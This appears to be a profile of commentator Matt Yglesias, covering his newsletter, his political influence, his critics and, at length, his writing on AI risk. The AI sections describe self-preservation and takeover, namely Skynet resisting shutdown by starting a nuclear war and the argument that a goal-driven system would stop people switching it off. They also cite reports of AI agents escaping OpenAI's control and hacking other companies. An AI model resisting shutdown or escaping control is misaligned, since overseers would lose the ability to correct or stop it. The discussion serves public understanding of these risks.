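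Independence doesn't explain all of this. Yglesias says his views were perhaps further from progressive opinion than he had realised, so he may have been discovering what he thought as much as changing his mind. He still thinks a carbon tax would be good policy. The inflation of 2021 and 2022 would have made almost anyone think harder about the price of petrol. But at Vox he had mostly left climate to colleagues, who had less reason than he did to think about Senate races. On his own he could consider climate policy and elections together, though he no longer had a climate team to correct his mistakes.

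### Other posts and the Biden White House

Yglesias has also worked for other organizations since 2020. He became a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that combines support for free markets with concern about inequality, and announced it in Slow Boring's *I'm a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center*. He quoted the center's description of itself, which credits progressives, liberals, moderates, conservatives and libertarians with one good idea each, and added, "I am all of those things!" He probably joined early in the newsletter's life, since the Niskanen Center's undated page *Matt Yglesias* describes *One Billion Americans* as recent and lists him as host of The Weeds. Grid, then a new Washington publication, made him editor-at-large and gave him a podcast with Laura McGann, according to Talking Biz News.

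In the newsletter's fourth year, he launched another podcast, Politix, which had its own subscription. In August 2025 Jerusalem Demsas left The Atlantic to start The Argument, a magazine that promises a "combative case for liberalism", and Yglesias signed on as a contributor (Sundberg, *A combative case for liberalism and a $4mm investment*, 2025). The magazine lists him as a columnist, and by October 2026 he and Demsas were co-hosting its podcast. The New York Times also published a column by him on the cost of living that month.

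Some of Yglesias's readers had considerable power under Biden. The Post profile, which Outside the Beltway quotes at length, cites the digital strategist Rob Blackie's ranking of whom members of Biden's transition team followed. Slow Boring tied for first among newsletters, and Yglesias came fourth among journalists. Ron Klain, Biden's chief of staff, told the Post that Yglesias "always makes you think" and shared his tweets, usually ones that praised the White House. In September 2022, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called him, and he then wrote that the administration seemed to be taking the economy in the right direction.

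That is good evidence that officials read him, but weak evidence that he changed their minds. People often follow writers they already agree with, and Klain had an obvious reason to share praise. If Yellen's call persuaded anyone, it was Yglesias. He said people often talk to him to draw attention to an internal disagreement, and that members of Congress sound as if they are talking to a therapist. An anonymous White House official told the Post that he was "not super influential" but "a prominent normie liberal", like Biden. Yglesias seems to have enjoyed the profile, and called that week's column *Slightly contrarian, mildly annoying, somewhat influential mailbag* (2023).

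The best case for his influence is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. White House staff reportedly passed his columns around while Democrats were reworking Build Back Better, Biden's failed spending package, into the smaller bill that became law. Yglesias wrote in *Have I been running the Biden Administration?* (2024) that he was proud of this. Still, the bill had to satisfy Senator Joe Manchin regardless of what columnists wrote. The post's title was sarcastic. Critics were crediting him with vast influence over a presidency that had ended in defeat, and he replied that he hadn't got the government he wanted.

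His influence on donors is easier to measure. In 2024, readers of his newsletter and Twitter feed gave over $1 million to candidates he recommended, many of them moderates in difficult races. Two of the ten House challengers he recommended won. One was Janelle Bynum of Oregon, whom Slow Boring had also backed in the primary against a left-wing candidate who had lost the seat to a Republican. Dan Osborn, an independent, lost his Senate race in Nebraska but ran 14 points ahead of Kamala Harris. Yglesias was looking for candidates who could outperform their party, so these results are better evidence of his judgment than of the donations' effect.

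### The case against the generalist

Critics on the left often complain that Yglesias writes confidently about things he doesn't understand. In *The Agony and the Ecstasy of Matt Yglesias*, Savage quotes the climate writer Dave Vetter, who accuses him and Noah Smith of writing "horrifically ill-informed, reactionary opinion pieces about subjects they know nothing about". Savage adds a long list of alleged errors. Some of these, such as ranking competition with China above climate change, are mostly disagreements about priorities, but others are plain misjudgments. In May 2022 Yglesias said that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, "is for real". He told the Post he had assumed there must be something to a company with a $20 billion valuation, "Even if I don't understand what a cryptocurrency exchange is." He had made much the same mistake over Iraq,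 relying on other people's apparent confidence because he supposed that those with access to secret intelligence wouldn't tell such a foolish lie.

Ganz (2026), in *Through a Glass, Smugly*, makes a more careful version of the complaint, that Yglesias passes off disputed claims as common sense. His example is the Times column, in which Yglesias wrote that Bill Clinton's economic prudence "helped produce a very strong economy". Ganz points out that Clinton chose deficit reduction reluctantly, after a fierce fight among his advisers, and that the Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from 3 to 6 percent anyway. In 2001, Clinton's own economists listed public policy as one of three causes of the boom, after new technology and changes in how businesses were organised. The end of the Cold War also let the government cut inflation-adjusted defence spending by about 30 percent between 1988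 and 1997.

Yglesias wrote only that prudence "helped", so none of this refutes his sentence. But it weakens the advice he drew from it, because a president who cuts the deficit today can't count on the same circumstances. In his December mailbag, Yglesias said Ganz had "a principled objection" to reading him fairly, a reply that doesn't address the 1990s.

In *The Incoherence of Matt Yglesias*, Shamshiri (2026) objects to Yglesias's "popularism", the idea that Democrats should stress their popular positions and play down divisive ones. Shamshiri finds that it offers almost no positive vision. That criticism is hard to reconcile with *How I would fix all of America's major problems* (2026), which Yglesias had published three days earlier. The post proposes a cash benefit for every family with children, starting with a large payment at birth, and a free tier of health care for everyone, paid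 for by a value-added tax.

In the same post he wrote that it makes no sense to hold policy opinions too strongly past a certain level of detail. He also took back some cranky remarks about dog parks, noting that he doesn't own a dog but that there are pickleball courts even though he doesn't play pickleball. In 2022 he had called it "dumb on my part" to treat cancelling student loans as a political liability for Democrats.

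Admitting mistakes is a good habit but doesn't prevent them. A better defence of Yglesias is that governing is a job for generalists. James Joyner, who wrote the Outside the Beltway post, concedes that a generalist can't match the experts on any one issue, and that they naturally find it galling when his views count for more than theirs. But a president deciding about oil leases has to weigh the climate, the price of petrol and the next Senate election, and few specialists cover all three. Howard Henderson, who studies criminal justice at Texas Southern University, told the Post that sometimes "you need people like Matt" to put ideas into a form that others can debate. The debate works best if people who know the subject join it before officials start passing the column around. Yglesias publishes at least four columns a week with one editor and little research help, so readers have to do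 much of the checking afterwards, in the comments.

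## How AI came into his writing, 2021 to 2026

In March 2021 Yglesias had the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper on The Weeds to explain why people should care about AI safety. Soon afterwards he talked to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, about why Karnofsky had turned to the same subject. Yglesias had known Karnofsky for years and took him very seriously. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) traces his interest to these two conversations. He says he has "dabbled" in writing about AI ever since, has discussed it on a podcast with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and constantly resists the urge to write about nothing else.

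Much of the worry is about AI alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI system pursue what its makers intend. A developer can specify a goal badly, or a system can learn a different goal from the one its developer had in mind. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or human extinction, and a badly aligned system could do that. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from a research institute that expects the worst, quotes a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The three most cited living AI scientists signed the statement. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, has put the chance at 10 percent over twenty years and on another occasion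 at more than 50 percent, so the estimates are rough.

### The case for *The Terminator*

On the podcast, Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2*, a favourite film of his childhood, and asked Piper whether that was for real. She said AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots that hate humanity had damaged work on the subject. A pseudonymous writer, skluug, transcribed the exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum and argued that the honest answer was yes. Skluug's reason was that researchers are worried about the premise of the films, that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and it may not share their goals.

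Yglesias had never been satisfied with Piper's answer either, and in April 2022 he took up skluug's point in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He wrote that the part that matters happens offscreen, though most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android with a shotgun. The American military hands its strategic defences to a computer system called Skynet, which starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity but isn't motivated by hatred in either of the first two films. In the first, it has concluded that all people are a threat, not just the enemy. In the second, it learns so fast that its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill them.

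For the opposing view, Yglesias cited a BBC article in which Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, said an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". The BBC argued that existing AI could play board games and recognise faces, which is very different from general intelligence, and that it was nowhere near controlling a body. Yglesias accepted the first point but called the second a red herring, since a computer can obviously fire a missile. He thought the real question was whether a machine could improve as quickly as Skynet does.

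He observed, without making a forecast, that computers had improved very fast before and that AI seemed to be doing so now. Within about two weeks, a French program had beaten eight world champions at bridge, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, an image generator, and Google had released PaLM, a language model. PaLM impressed him, but he couldn't think of a practical use for it. ChatGPT, which runs on the same kind of model, came out that November.

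The analogy faces better objections than the BBC's. As skluug concedes, the films give humans a roughly fair fight, and the machines never do anything especially clever, which is not what people who fear superintelligence expect. Some researchers also think a disaster could come from society's growing dependence on many AI systems that then fail. Someone watching for a sudden attack by one machine like Skynet could miss that. Yglesias's defence was that most people won't read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, which he had "kinda skimmed" himself, but that a popular film can at least get them to ask the right question.

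He also wanted a film of *The Caves of Steel*, one of Isaac Asimov's robot novels, because journalists could then explain why Asimov's laws of robotics wouldn't work. One law forbids robots from letting a human come to harm through inaction. A robot that followed it strictly would have to interfere constantly to prevent the slightest risks. To avoid that, it would need a human sense of when to apply the law, which the law doesn't supply.

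This is a fair defence of the films as an introduction, but Yglesias also used them as a guide to policy. In *Terminator 2* Sarah Connor destroys the research that would have produced Skynet, and the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias thought this was realistic, because the American, Russian and Chinese militaries all fear falling behind and so none of them will stop. An American law against AI research would just leave the research to China. William Gibson's novels have a Turing Police that prevents anyone from creating a general AI, but Yglesias couldn't see how to set one up, and it would be "unilateral disarmament" for America to adopt such a rule alone. He concluded that someone would have to solve the technical problem and build a safe superintelligent machine.

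That last step is too quick, because the argument works against a ban in one country but barely applies to an agreement among several. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much, and they still signed treaties limiting nuclear missiles. Missiles are easier to count than experiments inside a data centre, which is probably the best reason to doubt that a treaty on AI would hold. Yglesias didn't discuss this. In sample small talk he wrote for AI safety researchers, the researcher says that safe systems should also "preempt dangerous misaligned ones", which gives every group that trusts itself a reason to build such a system first.

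He had written the post partly because a student who wanted to work on AI safety complained that his classmates had never heard of it, and thought that Yglesias, as "a takes guy", should help. Yglesias admitted that he always struggled to come up with "tractable takes" about AI. Such takes are hard to find because Congress can't vote for a solution to the alignment problem the way it can vote on a housing bill. He also wasn't sure that public awareness mattered. He ended by having GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, write an essay on the film. The essay's view matched his own, and he judged that AI could not yet match the most skilled columnists.

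### Doomers, optimists and payroll taxes

By August 2024 he had spent several months reading and talking about AI without writing about it, and the quarrel between "doomers" and "optimists" was annoying him. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) pointed out that few people with safety concerns say humanity is doomed. He wrote that an unregulated electricity industry would kill a lot of people through pollution, but nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

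Most of the supposed optimists weren't very optimistic about AI either. Yglesias called them "normalizers", because they had the same opinions about AI as about crypto, social media or any other Silicon Valley product. Some worried about algorithmic bias or monopoly, and others hoped to get rich from start-ups, but hardly any expected superintelligence. Yglesias judged words by their usefulness, so he had good reason to drop the old labels, which made a disagreement about what AI will be able to do look like a difference in temperament.

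The new description made policy easier to write about, because a columnist who takes very capable AI seriously can ask what it would do to jobs and taxes without first settling whether it will kill everyone. In March 2025 the newsletter Understanding AI, by a former Vox colleague, republished a post on employment by Yglesias (2025), *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*. On 28 May, in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, he wrote that by 2028 AI might overshadow many of the issues that seemed crucial in 2025.

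He was criticizing Vice President JD Vance, who had told the columnist Ross Douthat that technology usually helps workers instead of replacing them. As an example, Vance said there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. Yglesias replied that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half, which he took mainly as evidence that the timing of such changes is hard to predict. Vance had also suggested that self-driving technology would let lorry drivers sleep more. Yglesias answered that the technology is expected to raise productivity by eliminating their jobs, and that "lying to people won't help". He added that Vance would never accept such an abstract appeal to productivity from someone defending free trade.

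Yglesias's own examples were more specific. Payroll taxes finance Social Security and Medicare, the federal programmes for retired people, so a fall in wages relative to the rest of the economy would bankrupt them sooner. Suppose wages make up 50 of a national income of 100 and the taxes take 15 percent of wages, bringing in 7.5. If AI raises national income to 120 while wages fall to 45, the taxes bring in 6.75, a tenth less, even though the country is a fifth richer. Yglesias called this "a dumb, avoidable problem", since a richer country can easily afford pensions if it taxes something other than work.

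He saw similar trouble with self-driving cars. If people don't mind long journeys in them, they will take more of them and fill the streets, unless cities charge for driving at busy times. He also expected AI to automate office work before construction. Digital entertainment might then become almost free while housing got scarcer, with zoning rules still in place.

Near the end of the post, Yglesias admitted to "a bit of a trick". He had warned of enormous change and then recommended policies he had liked for ten or fifteen years. He said his ideas weren't good or creative enough, and he left open what a government should tax once labour loses much of its value. The admission is fair, though a policy that made sense before AI and is more useful with it has a lot going for it. One reader compared the post with "The Automation Myth", a 2015 Vox article in which Yglesias told people to be terrified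 that robots *wouldn't* take their jobs, because productivity would then stagnate. In 2025 he still wanted productivity growth, but he worried more about who would benefit from it.

### Writer's block

In February 2026 Yglesias wrote in Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* that he was finding policy columns hard to write, and gave an article about teachers as an example. American schools once employed many of the country's most ambitious women for low pay because other professions were largely closed to them. As law, medicine and business opened up, schools gradually lost much of that talent. Yglesias thought AI might reverse this by reducing demand for people who mostly type on computers more than demand for teachers, leading some would-be lawyers and accountants to teach instead.

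His wife and editor, Kate Crawford, asked whether the same process might make a traditional education less valuable. Another objection, from Anthropic's AI model Claude, was that better recruitment would take years and AI would keep changing in the meantime. He decided that both objections applied to nearly everything he might write about the medium term. An article about schools in 2035, unlike one about next month's budget vote, depended on a forecast of AI that he couldn't make.

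The economist Brad DeLong, in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, quoted more of the argument. Yglesias didn't know whether AI would level off as one more big invention or explode into superintelligence. The labs, he wrote, were hoping for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same. If that worked, the gap between the models of 2026 and those of 2031 would be far larger than any gap so far, and current arguments about how useful chatbots are would hardly matter. He joked that saying AI might be a golden opportunity to recruit better police officers, or might mean that humans lose control of the planet, was "not a very good article!"

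DeLong thought Yglesias had "half-drunk" the Kool-Aid on AI, and was reminded of the crypto enthusiasts Ezra Klein used to meet in San Francisco. DeLong granted that AI would matter more than crypto, but he saw a language model as a natural-language front end to databases, along with very powerful statistical tools. He thought the real superintelligence was humanity's accumulated knowledge, which people have been storing and sharing since they invented writing. AI gave them better access to it, and he saw no sign of a machine that would dominate them. He thought giving up was almost surely irrational, since what people do about their problems over the next decade matters in any case.

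DeLong's last point is his best. If two futures are possible, a columnist can look for policies that do reasonably well in both, such as charging drivers to use congested roads. The teacher article fails that test because its argument works only if AI shrinks the legal profession without making school pointless. Yglesias was probably right to drop it, but he was wrong to think the same problem affects almost every medium-term question.

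DeLong's history is less reassuring than he makes it sound. By his rough estimates, technology improved by about 1 percent per thousand years before farming, 3 percent a century in the ancient world, 25 percent a century in the age of empires, and 2 percent a year since the 1870s, which compounds to a sevenfold improvement in a century. Progress has sped up several times in ways that people living beforehand would have found hard to imagine, so this history is odd evidence against another acceleration.

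Events since then have also gone against his description of AI. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Looking things up in a database doesn't produce a proof that nobody has written. That month, in *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) also quoted a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On 10 November the company said it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Yglesias had asked whether AI would speed up its own development, and by the end of the year that was a much more ordinary worry, although none of these events was the "rapid total overturning of human society" that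 DeLong couldn't find in February.

### Using the tools

Yglesias was by then using AI in his own work. A reader who had seen Halina Bennet's account of how the newsletter gets made asked why it mentioned so little AI when he was so bullish about it. Yglesias (2025) answered in *Cyborg Slow Boring*, a Boxing Day mailbag, that he mainly has language models write literature reviews, a job he used to give to a person. He finds the results better in some ways and worse in other important ones, but far faster and cheaper. He used to need a column in mind before a review was worth requesting, but the speed now lets him request one to explore a hunch. He also has Claude help him develop analogies. In the same mailbag he said that AI, which everyone knew was a big story, was even bigger than people realized.

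Yglesias doesn't use AI to write his prose. In April, Yglesias (2026) explained why in *Journalists should use A.I. more*. His strength is writing, especially writing fast, so handing that over would carry some risk and gain him little. Other journalists are excellent reporters who struggle to write. Newspapers used to pair them with a writer or give them a patient editor, but few can afford to now, and some of their reporting never gets done. Yglesias suggested that these reporters give a model their notes and interviews and ask it for story ideas. He argued that the point of journalism is to inform the public, and that how the work gets done is secondary. He was thinking particularly of state and local government, where coverage has collapsed, and he had tried automating some local journalism himself.

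The argument is persuasive where the alternative is no article. But a model can misread notes, and a town with one reporter has nobody else to catch the mistake. The reporter would have to check the draft against the notes, which would take some time, but probably much less than a bad writer spends on a first draft.

### Nvidia and the end of the world

Tyler Cowen, who had questioned Yglesias about *One Billion Americans*, had been challenging people who worry about AI to turn their fears into investment advice. If they really expected a disaster, presumably they should know what to buy or sell. Yglesias (2026) replied on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* and predicted that Cowen wouldn't like the answer.

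Yglesias explained that a "safetyist" believes that AI will become enormously powerful and that this carries a non-trivial chance of human extinction. The risk of extinction is the reason to want regulation, but the belief that AI will become powerful matters more to an investor. Safetyists had mostly advised him to bet on AI. He had followed some of their advice, such as to buy shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and it had paid off well. He hadn't followed the advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in shares, which would have paid off too. Some safetyists recommended options that make money only if the stock market rises very sharply.

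The argument is sound but limited. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies gives nobody a reason to prefer one share to another, because every investment would be worthless if that happened. It does give people a reason to save less and spend sooner, and Cowen could fairly ask whether safetyists do that. He could also ask about disasters short of extinction, such as an AI-run cyberattack that wrecks the banks, since someone who expects one of those first could bet on a crash and survive to collect the winnings. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that the safetyist view looked so much like optimism to an investor. If he still owns the Nvidia shares, a slowdown in AI would probably cost him money, so his portfolio gives him no reason to exaggerate the danger.

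A reader asked in the same mailbag whether an international agreement to slow AI would burst the bubble and sink the economy. Yglesias set aside the question of governance and disputed the economics. He argued that the workers, money and materials going into data centres would otherwise be used elsewhere, so although building them accounts for much of recent growth, it doesn't follow that there would be little growth without it. That is right over several years but less comforting over several months, because an electrician can't move from a data centre to a block of flats that nobody has started building.

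### The Coxon resignation

The day before that mailbag, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and said he was leaving over recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his warning that the labs would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and were "gambling with our lives". His post got about 100 million views or more within days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, including Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a nearly identical complaint and got far less attention.

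Yglesias at first saw little significance in the resignation. He later put this down to over-familiarity, since he had known for years that many people at the AI companies thought their work might kill everyone. Four days after the mailbag, he published his plan to save the world from rogue AI, which began by explaining to "jaded safety-heads" why this resignation was different.

Part of his explanation was timing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that over the summer, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) gives a similar account, in which years of attempts to raise alarm about AI had little effect until conditions changed in 2026.

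Yglesias put more weight on the resignation itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have all said that AI could be extremely dangerous, but have kept building it. Most people conclude that they don't mean it, and that the warnings are marketing or a ploy for favorable regulation. Coxon did what an ordinary person would expect of someone who believed the warnings. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, and it gave the public a reason to listen, but sincere people can be wrong about the risk. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security specialists wanted tighter oversight because of the incidents already on record, but saw no reason to panic.

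Yglesias asked sceptics to argue about the risk instead of calling the worriers weird, though he wasn't trying to convert the sceptics. He agreed that the worriers were eccentric, since only an eccentric would have devoted a career to superintelligence ten years earlier, but said they had also shown great foresight about technology and business and become very rich. This is uncomfortably close to his reasoning about Sam Bankman-Fried. Getting rich from AI shows that someone was right about how capable it would become, but is much weaker evidence about whether it will kill people. He had better grounds for his view here than with cryptocurrency, though, because he had been talking to these people since before ChatGPT and understood what they believed.

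He then explained why most of them stay in their jobs. In 2015 Google was almost alone in the field, and Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they didn't want one profit-seeking company to own a powerful and dangerous technology. People worried about safety thus helped create the industry they now worry about. This history counts against the *Terminator* post's conclusion, "build a safe one first." OpenAI's founders set out to do roughly that, and they ended up adding competitors to the race.

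By September 2026, Yglesias thought a generalist columnist who knew the safety community could finally write something useful about AI. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described the industry's alarm and the struggle to turn warnings into action. Yglesias advised AI professionals on what to do with their concerns and proposed an "order of operations" for preventing "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement". In 2022 he had dismissed a national ban on AI research and put his hopes in engineers. His new target was much narrower than AI research as a whole, and he now expected politics to help. The two positions are compatible, because a government could restrain the most dangerous kind of development and leave the rest alone. But it would still have to answer his old question about China, since a Chinese lab that kept going could reach recursive self-improvement first.
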